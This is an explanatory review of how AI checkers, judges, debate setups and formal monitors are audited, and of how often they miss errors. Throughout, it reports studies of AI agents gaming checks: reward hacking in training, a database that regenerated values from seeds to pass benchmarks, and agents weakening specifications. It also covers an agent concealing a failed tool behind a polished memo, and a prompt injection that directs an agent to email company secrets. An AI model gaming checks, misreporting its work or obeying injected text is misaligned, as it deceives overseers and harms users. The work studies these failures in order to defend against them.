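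One program in the study was supposed to build a tree with a requested total for the sizes of its branches, or answer "No" if that was impossible. Judging alone, Qwen3.5-35B went through the sample cases, produced a table of tick marks and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the program's lower limit for the total was too small. The judge worked out that the true minimum for a tree with three nodes is 5, then tested a requested total of 3, a case neither debater had mentioned. The program built a tree with a total of 5 instead of answering "No", so the judge rejected it.

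In another case, the critic correctly reported to the gpt-oss judge that a program gave the wrong answer for an input of 0. The judge wrote that the code had a special rule for 0, which it did not, and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 99%.

A judge that does its own work can still be wrong. In one debate, the proposer and critic both correctly said a program was sound, but the Qwen judge overruled them because of a bug it had invented. The line above the supposed bug prevented that problem. The judge had been instructed to construct its own test of the program, which may have encouraged it to find a fault.

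Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong and the judge checks what the critic says. In all five pairings, these conditions either both held or both failed, so it's unclear which matters more. Claude Opus labeled the transcripts, and no person checked its labels. But the conditions suggest a simple test to run before adopting debate. On a small set of answers whose correctness is already known, developers can compare the critic's verdicts with those of the judge alone, then read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

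### Training with debate

The May study measured single verdicts and trained no models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind in August 2026, reports training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, whose reward was the share of votes against. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure progress.

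Without a critic, accuracy rose to 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising because the solver was learning to win approval for wrong answers. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near there, and the judge's verdicts remained about as accurate as before. Training on the right answers themselves reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between that and the 72.6% peak. The stability matters more in practice than the small gain of two points, because a developer without the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

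Rebuttals helped here when the judge was very weak, though they added nothing in the May study. The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Adding a rebuttal from the solver then raised accuracy almost to that of the standard judge with one critique.

Debate also needed a word limit. Without one, critics wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave a critic little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. They note that this happened in a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, where the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Both studies used mathematics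 with known answers, so it remains unclear whether debate works as well on questions of judgement, where it is harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

### Auditing the checker

Whatever the design, its error rates have to come from work whose quality someone already knows. Suppose an auditor takes 200 sound outputs, plants one error in a copy of each, and gives the 200 faulty copies to the checker. It passes 30 of them, so the estimated miss rate is 15%. A different 200 errors might have given a different figure. For an observed rate *m* in *n* cases, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the result:

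*(m + z²/2n ± z√(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With *m* = 0.15 and *n* = 200, the interval runs from about 11% to 21%. Halving its width would take about four times as many errors.

The auditor also gives the checker the 200 sound originals. If it rejects 12, the false rejection rate is 6%, with an interval from about 3.5% to 10%. A pass multiplies the odds that an output is sound by 0.94/0.15, or about 6.3. The multiplier would be about 4.4 at the unfavourable ends of both intervals and about 9 at the favourable ends.

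An average miss rate can hide a kind of error that the checker often misses, so the auditor should count each kind separately, even though this leaves fewer cases of each. If 20 of the 200 errors are security flaws and the checker catches all 20, its miss rate for security flaws could still be as high as 16%. As with the 3/*n* rule, the cases must also be independent. If the 200 errors come from only ten documents, the uncertainty may be greater than the interval indicates.

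The figures apply only to the checker as tested, so a new prompt, a different model or a lower effort setting requires a new audit.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors are convenient because the auditor knows what they are and where. They can be easier to find than natural errors, since an edit may clash with the text around it, while an AI that misunderstands a task tends to make a consistent mistake throughout. They can also be harder to find, because many natural errors are obvious, such as a program that won't start. An auditor who plants only subtle flaws will make the checker look worse than it would be in use.

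Recent results differ widely. Farrag's models accepted about 1% of short programs with known bugs, while the Claude models accepted at least 45% of the wrong Django patches at every setting. This is partly because the Django code is larger and the patches were real attempts by AI agents. Shen and colleagues also chose wrong patches that had already passed the project's ordinary tests, which removed the easy errors. A team that runs tests before AI review should expect a rate closer to the Django figure, while a team that sends untested work to the reviewer would have many errors that are easier to catch. It is safest to audit with both planted errors and real past failures, and to report the results separately.

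Planting errors to test a reviewer also leaves the rest of the work unexamined. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted errors in AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and counted it as a false alarm if a reviewer reported a real defect that was already there.

### Where the right answers come from

The labels in an audit shouldn't come from a model similar to the checker. Suppose the checker really misses 30 of 200 natural errors, and the model that labels the outputs overlooks 20 of the same 30. Those 20 outputs count as good work, correctly passed. The audit finds 10 misses among 180 errors and reports a miss rate of 5.6% instead of 15%. Tests, experts and later events, such as a customer reporting the fault, are better sources because they are less likely to fail in the same places. (The next section looks at how often models do share mistakes.)

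Tests can also be wrong. Farrag repeated an earlier study in which models had rejected many supposedly correct programs, and found that one of the earlier study's sets of tests never ran. A further search found defects in 79 programs that an audit of the labels had accepted as correct. Correcting the labels lowered the false rejection rate for bare verdicts from 10.6% to 3.7%, because many of the apparent false alarms were correct rejections. The 3.7% figure may be somewhat too low, because the search concentrated on programs that reviewers had rejected.

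Shen and colleagues avoided that problem by rechecking all 90 of their labels, and they changed 11, in both directions. If they had rechecked only the cases where the reviewer disagreed with the label, every correction would have made the reviewer look better. However, a Claude model judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the problem report may not require what the failing test checks. Some of the apparent misses may therefore have been reasonable passes.

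Bad tests can reverse the result of a comparison. In earlier work on the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, Elasky and colleagues reported that debate made judges accept far more wrong programs. They later traced this result to faults in the benchmark. One test required three files in the same folder to have the same name, which no file system allows, so every correct program failed it. When judges correctly accepted those programs, the benchmark counted each acceptance as an error.

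### Results for code and proofs in 2026

For AI-written patches like those in Django, approval from even the best reviewer adds only modest confidence that a patch is correct. Shen and colleagues calculate that if 83.3% of incoming patches are correct, the share rises to 90.9% among those that pass review by Opus at medium effort. They conclude that no setting they tested is a strong filter for wrong patches.

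*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 past code changes that had each introduced a known defect into a real project. The best reviewers found about a third of the defects. The projects had accepted all of the changes, so people had let these defects through too. The models were also older than those in the Django study. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the defects, although 78% of its comments were useful, so a team could not have told from the comments alone how many defects it missed.

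In this kind of audit, someone has to decide whether a reviewer's comment describes the known defect, and Pereira and colleagues used AI judges for this. On 60 reviews, one judge agreed with the majority of three expert developers 71.7% of the time, so the judges' errors also affect the measured detection rates. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a similar problem with errors in mathematical papers. When an error is labeled only as being in Theorem 1, the paper's AI judge credits a checker for reporting an error in Proposition 1.1, which is part of that theorem, even though the real error may be in Proposition 1.2.

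Written proofs are hard to grade, even for people. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, each designed to lose particular marks. Two experts graded 48 solutions, each out of 7 marks. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one mark 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, higher than any of the 20 AI models in the study achieved. Because the experts disagree, an audit against a single expert's marks can't show that a grader is perfect.

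An AI judge can report nearly the same overall accuracy as human experts while disagreeing with them on individual answers. *GTBench* (2026) reports that an AI judge put GPT-5's accuracy on graduate-level graph theory proofs at 82%, and human experts put it at 81%. Yet the judge's agreement with the individual experts was mostly moderate, at 0.48 to 0.64. On one topic, the experts identified the main fault as invented content, while the judge identified it as a wrong choice of algorithm, possibly because it had trouble spotting subtle mistakes in definitions. A judge like this may be good enough to compare models, because errors in both directions partly cancel out across many proofs, but that doesn't help when checking a single proof.

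### Threshold and human review

Many checkers can give a score instead of a pass or fail. If a model gives only verdicts, a developer can ask it several times and use the share of passes as the score, as Kenton and colleagues did. This works only if the verdicts vary. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 reviews, none of the verdicts changed. In Farrag's study, 28 of 167 rejections of correct programs became acceptances the second time.

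The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad. At one threshold, the checker misses 15% of bad outputs and rejects 6% of good ones, so it passes 15 bad outputs and rejects 54 good ones. At a stricter threshold, it misses 5% and rejects 20%, so it passes five bad outputs and rejects 180 good ones. The stricter threshold stops ten more bad outputs but rejects 126 more good ones, so it is worth using if missing one bad output does more harm than rejecting about 13 good ones. The developer should then measure the error rates again on fresh cases, because a threshold tuned to one set of examples will look better on that set than elsewhere.

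Once the checker is in use, people should review a random sample of its passes as well as its rejections. Suppose it passes 10,000 outputs and rejects 1,000. Reviewers examine 300 of the passes and find six bad, which suggests about 200 bad outputs among all the passes. They examine 100 of the rejections and find 60 bad, which suggests about 600 among all the rejections. The checker therefore missed about 200 of 800 naturally occurring errors, or 25%, even if it missed only 15% of the errors planted to test it.

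Six bad outputs in 300 passes are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the share of bad outputs among passes runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%, so the miss rate could be anywhere between 13% and 42%, even if the estimate for the rejections is exact. Most of the reviewing effort should therefore go into the passes. Reviewers who looked only at rejections would learn how many good outputs the checker had turned away, but would never see an error it had missed.

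## When checkers share mistakes or are optimised against

An audit measures how often one checker misses errors in one set of work. People who rely on that figure often also assume that a second checker would catch most of what the first one missed, and that nothing has searched for outputs that pass the check. Either assumption can fail even if the checker stays the same.

### Programs that fail together

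Engineers ran into shared mistakes long before AI checkers existed. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, the versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, both fail on the same run once in a million runs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a test of whether real programs fail independently.

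Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a version they trusted. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same input in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so that independent failures would have produced. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed.

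Many of the students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. Others considered only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. About half of all the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier project. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce shared faults.

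Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They used 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance test. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still helped, since a single program failed 387 tests on average and a group of three failed 131. About two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. But with independent failures, the average group would have failed less than one test in the million.

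### Language models that make the same mistakes

AI checkers can share mistakes with each other and with the AI they check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when from different companies. Errors in the answer key may explain part of the agreement between accurate models, since they would both choose a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

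Simple agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes, because two accurate models agree on most questions anyway. If two models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that allows for this:

*similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)*

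If the two models in the example were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine the measure to account for which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are. By the refined measure, leading models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable.

An AI judge is likely to pass a mistake that it would make itself. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, judges marked written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate (51% against 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

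A model is also more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models answered questions about medical images and then judged every wrong answer that any of them had given. All six showed this bias, even after the researchers adjusted for how readily each model accepted wrong answers and how convincing its own errors were.

Larger panels of judges help less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine judges were wrong, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, *φ*, into a number of independent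 votes:

*effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)*

With *k* = 9 judges and *φ* = 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, far below the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

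People disagree about many of these items, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings, and several of the judges were old models by 2026. But questions with more definite answers can show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

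### Testing a pair of checkers

Anyone who plans to use two checkers can measure how many errors they both miss. If the checkers miss errors independently, then:

*share that both miss = miss rate of A × miss rate of B*

Suppose an auditor gives two checkers the same 200 faulty outputs. Checker A misses 30 (15%) and checker B misses 40 (20%). If their misses were independent, about 200 × 0.15 × 0.20 = 6 outputs would get past both. If 21 get past both, the pair's miss rate is 10.5% instead of 3%. B then misses 21 of the 30 errors that A misses, or 70%, so it is much less useful as a second check than its overall miss rate suggests. With only 30 cases, the 95% interval for that 70% is wide, from about 52% to 83%, but even the low end is far above B's overall miss rate of 20%.

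Two of the 1986 programs are an extreme example of shared failures. In a million tests, version 8 failed 323 times and version 20 failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would be expected to fail together on about 0.3 tests. Instead, version 20 failed all 323 tests that version 8 failed, even though it passed more than 99.9% of tests overall.

A correlation gives the same information in another form. If two checkers have the same miss rate *m* and their misses have correlation *φ*, then:

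*share that both miss = m² + φm(1 − m)*

For *m* = 0.15 and a correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's panel, this is about 7.2%, compared with 2.25% if the misses were independent.

To count the errors that both checkers miss, an auditor has to know about those errors from some other source. Two checkers may miss more of the same errors than expected because they reason alike, or because those errors are hard for any checker to find. The risk to the user is the same in both cases, but replacing one of the models is more likely to help if the two share a particular blind spot.

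### What makes checkers err differently

Using a model from another company as the reviewer can help, but the evidence is mixed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* tested reviewers on work by Claude Opus 4.6 that contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same Claude model, without the conversation that had produced the work, together found 42.7% of the errors. One such review and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

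A checker can also catch its own model's mistakes if it works from different information. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons. The checker can compare several attempts at a task and investigate where they disagree. It can concentrate on one claim, look up a source or repeat a calculation. It can also follow a checklist that people wrote after earlier failures, which may include requirements that every attempt left out.

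*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) looks for a different kind of evidence instead of another model's opinion. Running a program can provide such evidence, because a test can reveal a crash that every model missed when reading the code, although the chosen test inputs can miss other bugs. Checking a proof with several independent Lean kernels offers similar protection, since the kernels have different bugs.

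### Many attempts at one checker

A checker's miss rate applies to a single output. If an AI can keep trying until something passes, the chance that a bad output gets through is much higher. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, study this problem in systems where an AI proposes actions and a gate admits or blocks them. If the gate wrongly admits each bad action with probability *a*, and *n* bad actions get independent checks, then:

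*P(at least one gets through) = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ*

With *a* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, this chance is 63%. With *a* = 0.05, it is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after 50. Varied proposals and repeated attempts are enough, even if the AI isn't trying to fool the gate. If the checks aren't independent, the chance can be as high as *n* × *a* (up to 1), or it can stay at *a* if the gate always makes the same decision about all the candidates.

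Retries do the most damage on tasks the AI can't do. Suppose an AI always solves 500 of 1,000 tasks and never solves the other 500, and its checker passes every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. With one attempt per task, 500 correct answers and about five wrong ones pass, so 99% of the passed answers are correct. If the AI may try each task up to 100 times, about 317 of the 500 impossible tasks eventually produce a wrong answer that passes. Only 61% of the passed answers are then correct, even though the checker still passes just 1% of the wrong answers it sees. Anyone who reports a pass should therefore also report how many attempts came before it.

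Wan and colleagues propose that the gate approve a whole set of actions at once, with a limit on the chance that the set contains any bad action. The AI can then choose any action in the set. They prove that such a limit is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee about the approved actions that holds for every possible AI, including one designed to defeat the gate. The guarantee requires that the AI can act only through the gate and that its proposals don't influence which actions the gate approves. The risk still adds up over time. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 at each step, the chance of executing a bad action at some point in 1,000 steps is at most 1%.

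For a list of 100 candidates, a simple way to keep the total risk below 1% is to require a miss rate of 0.01% for each. This works even if the errors are correlated, but the requirement would be hard for an AI checker to meet. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming such a rate would take about 30,000 bad examples without a miss. A gate that applies a fixed rule adds no random error of its own, so the remaining risk comes from errors in how it measures the situation.

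### Training against a checker

Training can have a similar effect to retrying, because it also produces many outputs and favours those that pass. But the model also learns from the outputs that pass, so its later outputs are more likely to exploit the checker's weaknesses.

Suppose a checker passes a bad output only if it cites an impressive but irrelevant source, and 1% of a model's bad outputs do this, so the checker's miss rate is 1%. Training then rewards whatever passes. The model may learn to do more good work, but the only bad outputs rewarded are those with an irrelevant source. If nearly all the model's bad outputs come to include one, the miss rate approaches 100%, although the checker hasn't changed. Kenton and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they trained a model without a critic, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

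An audit from before training therefore gives little information about the trained model. Developers need to measure the miss rate again on the new model's outputs, using evidence that played no part in training. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) recommends keeping some evaluation cases out of the agent's development for this reason. These cases become less useful if developers use them to choose among many versions of a model, because the chosen version may have scored best partly because of errors in the evaluation.

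### A database that stored no data

An AI can also pass every test with a program that is useless for its purpose. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write and repeatedly improve key-value stores, simple databases that store each value under a key. After about 12 rounds without progress, one database became about six times faster and still passed its correctness checks. A surprised reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that should have looked up stored data.

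The benchmark generated each value from its key and a small starting number, or seed. The agent noticed this, so its database kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever the benchmark read it. All the answers were correct, and everything now fitted in memory. But the database never stored the values, so it would have been useless for data that couldn't be recalculated.

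In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call this reward hacking, which they define as scoring well by exploiting a gap in the requirements or in the assumed conditions. Both had gaps here. The requirements did not include a rule that the database must store whatever its users supply, and the test values were predictable in a way that real data isn't. Extra AI reviewers may not help, because they read the same incomplete requirements.

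Krentsel and colleagues add that a machine-checked proof would not close these gaps. Requiring a proof that the database returns the last value written, for every possible value, would have exposed this trick, because a 16-byte seed can't distinguish all possible longer values. But the trick could have passed if the proof were allowed to assume the benchmark's way of generating values.

Liu and colleagues recommend test values with hidden randomness and checks that restart the database or put its memory under pressure. An AI auditor in their system also regularly reads the code for such tricks and adds tests to catch them. When they used the programming agent Claude Code without this system, it found other tricks. In one setup it cut values to a fixed size, and in another it postponed some work to a stage that the benchmark didn't time.

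### Cheating that spreads between agents

When agents work together, an agent that sees a checker accept a teammate's cheat could copy it. One successful cheat could therefore lead to many more, so testing each agent alone may underestimate how much a group would cheat.

If agents copied each other's cheats, more of the work reaching the checker would be bad, so a pass would be weaker evidence that the work was good, even if the checker's error rates stayed the same. A missed cheat could therefore do harm beyond the one bad output. Catching a cheat may not be enough if other agents still see the attempt and try a variation of it, so developers may also need to limit what agents can see of each other's work.

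### The pressure on formal proofs

Formal proofs are much less vulnerable to repeated attempts. An agent can submit a million faulty proofs to Lean, and the kernel will reject every one that doesn't exploit a bug. But an agent rewarded for finishing a proof also gains by making the statement easier to prove. It might add an assumption, weaken a conclusion or change a definition. Any of these changes can let it succeed where it would otherwise have failed, without any error in the proof.

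If an AI checks whether the formal statement still matches the request, the selection formula applies to that check. Claimcheck missed 5.5% of the unfaithful Dafny specifications in its test. If errors were independent, an agent that submitted ten different unfaithful specifications would have about a 43% chance of getting at least one past a checker with that miss rate. The agent could then prove that its program meets that specification, and both the AI check and the proof check would pass.

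An agent can't gain by weakening the statement if someone else fixes it and its definitions before the work begins. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis came from Mathlib, so searching for a proof could not weaken it. Most software has no ready-made specification, and an agent that writes both the program and its specification is under pressure to make the specification easy to meet.

### The limits of outside filters

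*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, there can be harmful outputs that no efficient filter outside the model can distinguish from safe ones. The proof constructs both a special model and a special standard of harm, so it does not show that ordinary systems produce such outputs, or that filters are useless against the harmful outputs those systems do produce. Ball and colleagues note that a filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. They are more concerned with cases such as a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

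They also defend the use of contrived examples, because weaknesses in cryptography that once looked artificial have led to real attacks. In 2016, thieves used one such weakness to take more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network. This is a good reason not to treat an outside filter as a guarantee, particularly against a model that may be hiding harmful content. For an ordinary system, a measured miss rate is a better guide to how much harm a filter will let through, if the measurement uses outputs from the current model and counts the attempts.

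## Combining proofs with AI checkers

AI checkers can read ordinary language, and formal tools can reliably check exact statements, so researchers have begun to combine the two. An AI translates informal material into exact statements where possible, a formal tool checks those statements, and people decide what the original material was meant to say.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes this division of labour for decisions by public agencies. The same division is also used commercially. According to *VERAFI* (2025), Amazon's Bedrock service includes checks that translate ordinary language into logic for a solver.

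People are still needed because some requests have more than one reasonable reading. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a tool that has an AI translate the same medical-device requirement several times. If the translations disagree, the requirement may be ambiguous, and someone who knows the device can choose the right reading. Formal tools can help people make such decisions. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) built a tool that writes a readable description of which requests a cloud system's access rules allow, and measures how closely the description matches the rules. In a user study, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing a rule change.

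The translation is the weakest step. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), an AI translated steps of informal proofs about programs into logic, and a manual review found 90 of 108 translations correct. Some translations left out a condition that an earlier step had established. Such an error can make a solver reject sound reasoning or accept flawed reasoning. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), which translates whole programs for a verifier, warns against treating its results as end-to-end formal verification, because nobody has proved the translations correct.

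### FormalJudge

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, use this approach to check AI agents. Their system works in four steps:

1. An AI model breaks the request into simple facts to look for in the agent's record.
2. Software reads facts such as prices directly from the record where it can. A model supplies the rest, mostly by answering yes-or-no questions about the relevant part of the record.
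3. A model writes rules in Dafny that combine the facts.
4. The solver Z3 determines whether the facts satisfy the rules.

In one example, a user asks for a trip to Paris on a budget of $800 and adds that, if the trip involves a flight, the hotel must start on arrival day. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. FormalJudge turns the request into two rules:

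*total cost ≤ budget*

*if there is a flight, check-in date ≥ arrival date*

The $750 total is within the budget, but check-in is a day before arrival, so the second rule fails and FormalJudge rejects the trip. A judge that reads the whole record at once might overlook the one-day mismatch.

The verdict is right, but the second rule is weaker than the request. A hotel stay starting on 17 March would also satisfy it, which would leave the traveller with nowhere to sleep on the first night. The solver would correctly report that the rule holds, so FormalJudge would pass a trip that breaks the request. A faithful rule would require the two dates to be equal.

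Another example has a similar gap. A user asks an agent to help claim a prize promised in a suspicious email. One requirement is that the agent warn about signs of a scam, but the Dafny rule forbids only encouraging the user without a warning. An agent that read the email aloud and made no comment would pass, with the explanation "Properly warned about scam".

Breaking a judgement into simple questions can still help a lot. In a third case, an agent had to summarise a PDF about media ethics. The file failed to open, but the agent wrote a polished memo and didn't mention the problem. A plain AI judge called the agent honest. FormalJudge checked separately whether a tool had failed, whether the agent had given a substantial answer, and whether it had disclosed any problem. It found that a tool had failed and that the agent had given a substantial answer without disclosing a problem, which its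 rules class as deception.

### How much the solver contributes

Zhou and colleagues tested FormalJudge on the records of seven AI agents in three benchmarks, and report an average improvement of 16.6% over AI judges. Their detailed results put the average gain over a plain judge at nearly 18 percentage points. Against a judge that could write and run its own checks in Python, the gain was about 11 points:

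| Benchmark | Gain over a plain judge | Gain over a judge that writes Python |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (unsafe actions) | 16.3 points | 9.8 points |
| VitaBench (errands such as booking travel) | 8.6 points | 5.0 points |
| Deceivers (made-up results) | 28.3 points | 19.0 points |

Zhou and colleagues say the correct answers came from a majority vote of three AI models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In their more detailed description of VitaBench, however, Claude Opus 4.5 alone supplied them. That model also ran inside FormalJudge and the rival judges in this comparison. A high score on VitaBench therefore means that FormalJudge often agreed with Claude, and any mistake they shared would have counted as a success.

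The labels for Deceivers came mostly from how the researchers set up the tasks. They broke the agent's tools and counted a record as deceptive if the agent gave a substantial answer without disclosing the failure. One of FormalJudge's rules for deception is almost word for word the same. The largest gains may therefore come partly from giving FormalJudge the definition used to label the records. This may also partly explain why a model with 7 billion parameters, using FormalJudge, caught more than 90% of deception by agents with 72 billion parameters.

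Zhou and colleagues argue that Python checks are weaker because they test particular cases, while Dafny can prove a property for all inputs. In their examples, though, every fact already has a fixed value, so the last step only evaluates a formula such as 750 ≤ 800, and ordinary code would give the same result. Measuring how much Dafny adds would require giving a Python program the same facts and rules, which the comparison didn't do.

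FormalJudge can also show an agent which Dafny rules it broke and have it try again. On Agent-SafetyBench, three rounds of this feedback raised Claude Opus 4.5's safety score from 70.7% to 99.8%. Weaker agents finished lower, with Qwen-14B rising from 34.3% to 74.2% and Qwen-7B from 30.8% to 49.4%. The feedback is a good way to get an agent to follow known rules, but it also shows the agent exactly what the checker tests. A separate AI model gave the final verdicts, which lends the 99.8% some independent support but doesn't prove that the agent was safe.

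The "mathematical guarantees" that Zhou and colleagues describe cover only the last step, from facts and rules to a verdict. If a model answers 15 questions about a record and each answer has an independent 98% chance of being right, all 15 are right only 74% of the time. A wrong answer won't always change the verdict, but the solver can't detect it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that most of the remaining errors come from breaking down the request and extracting the facts, and that formal verification can't fix these.

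### Which way a rule may be wrong

The hotel rule shows that the direction of a translation error matters. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) distinguishes rules that someone enforces from rules that someone relies on. A rule to enforce must be sufficient, meaning that whatever satisfies the rule also satisfies the intent. A rule to rely on must be necessary, meaning that whatever satisfies the intent also satisfies the rule. "Check-in no earlier than arrival" is necessary but not sufficient. A taxi company could rely on it when planning pickups, but a checker that enforces it will let bad bookings through.

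Acar and Goldweber have an AI propose several formal versions of a request, and a solver sorts them from strict to loose. The method starts with a strict version that meets the request. Before the method moves to a looser version, a second AI considers only the extra cases that version would allow. In the hotel example, the second AI would consider whether a check-in after the arrival day still meets the request. It does not, so the method would keep the rule that the dates must be equal.

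If the AI wrongly answers no, the rule is stricter than necessary but still safe to enforce. Only a wrong yes can allow a violation. Acar and Goldweber prove in Lean that the chosen rule is sufficient if every yes is correct.

In tests on security requirements for Amazon's cloud, experts judged the chosen rule safe in all 20 cases. Choosing the most common translation gave an unsafe rule in 25% of them. When the same AI judged each translation as a whole, it also chose an unsafe rule in 25% of cases and rejected every translation in another 30%, so the improvement seems to come from asking narrower questions. Twenty successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. In another 152 cases, people inspected the choices that an AI judge flagged as suspicious and confirmed that three were unsafe. The judge may have missed others.

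### Monitors around an unverified AI

Once a rule is strong enough to enforce, a monitor can apply it before an agent acts. Guaranteed safe AI requires a proof about how the AI will behave, but a monitor can treat the AI as a black box that might attempt anything.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor of this kind called FORGE. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document, and hidden text in the document tells the agent to email company secrets to an attacker. One of FORGE's rules is:

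*block a message to an outsider if it depends on untrusted input and on sensitive data*

FORGE records everything the agent reads and does, and which earlier events could have influenced each new one. When the agent tries to send the email, FORGE traces the email back to both the supplier's document and a secret file, and blocks it. FORGE can do this without detecting the attack or working out why the agent is trying to send the email.

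The guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor, the facts it receives are accurate, and the policy matches what the user intended. An AI can translate a written policy into FORGE's rules, but Palumbo and colleagues note that the translation has no formal guarantee, so someone has to check it. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a similar system with a Lean proof that its procedure for approving actions follows the policy. That guarantee also depends on a reviewed policy and trusted inputs.

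In one test, an agent that had only a written instruction not to leak data sent secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, it never did. Five trials without a leak are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The rule is better evidence because it blocks every such message as long as the three conditions hold.

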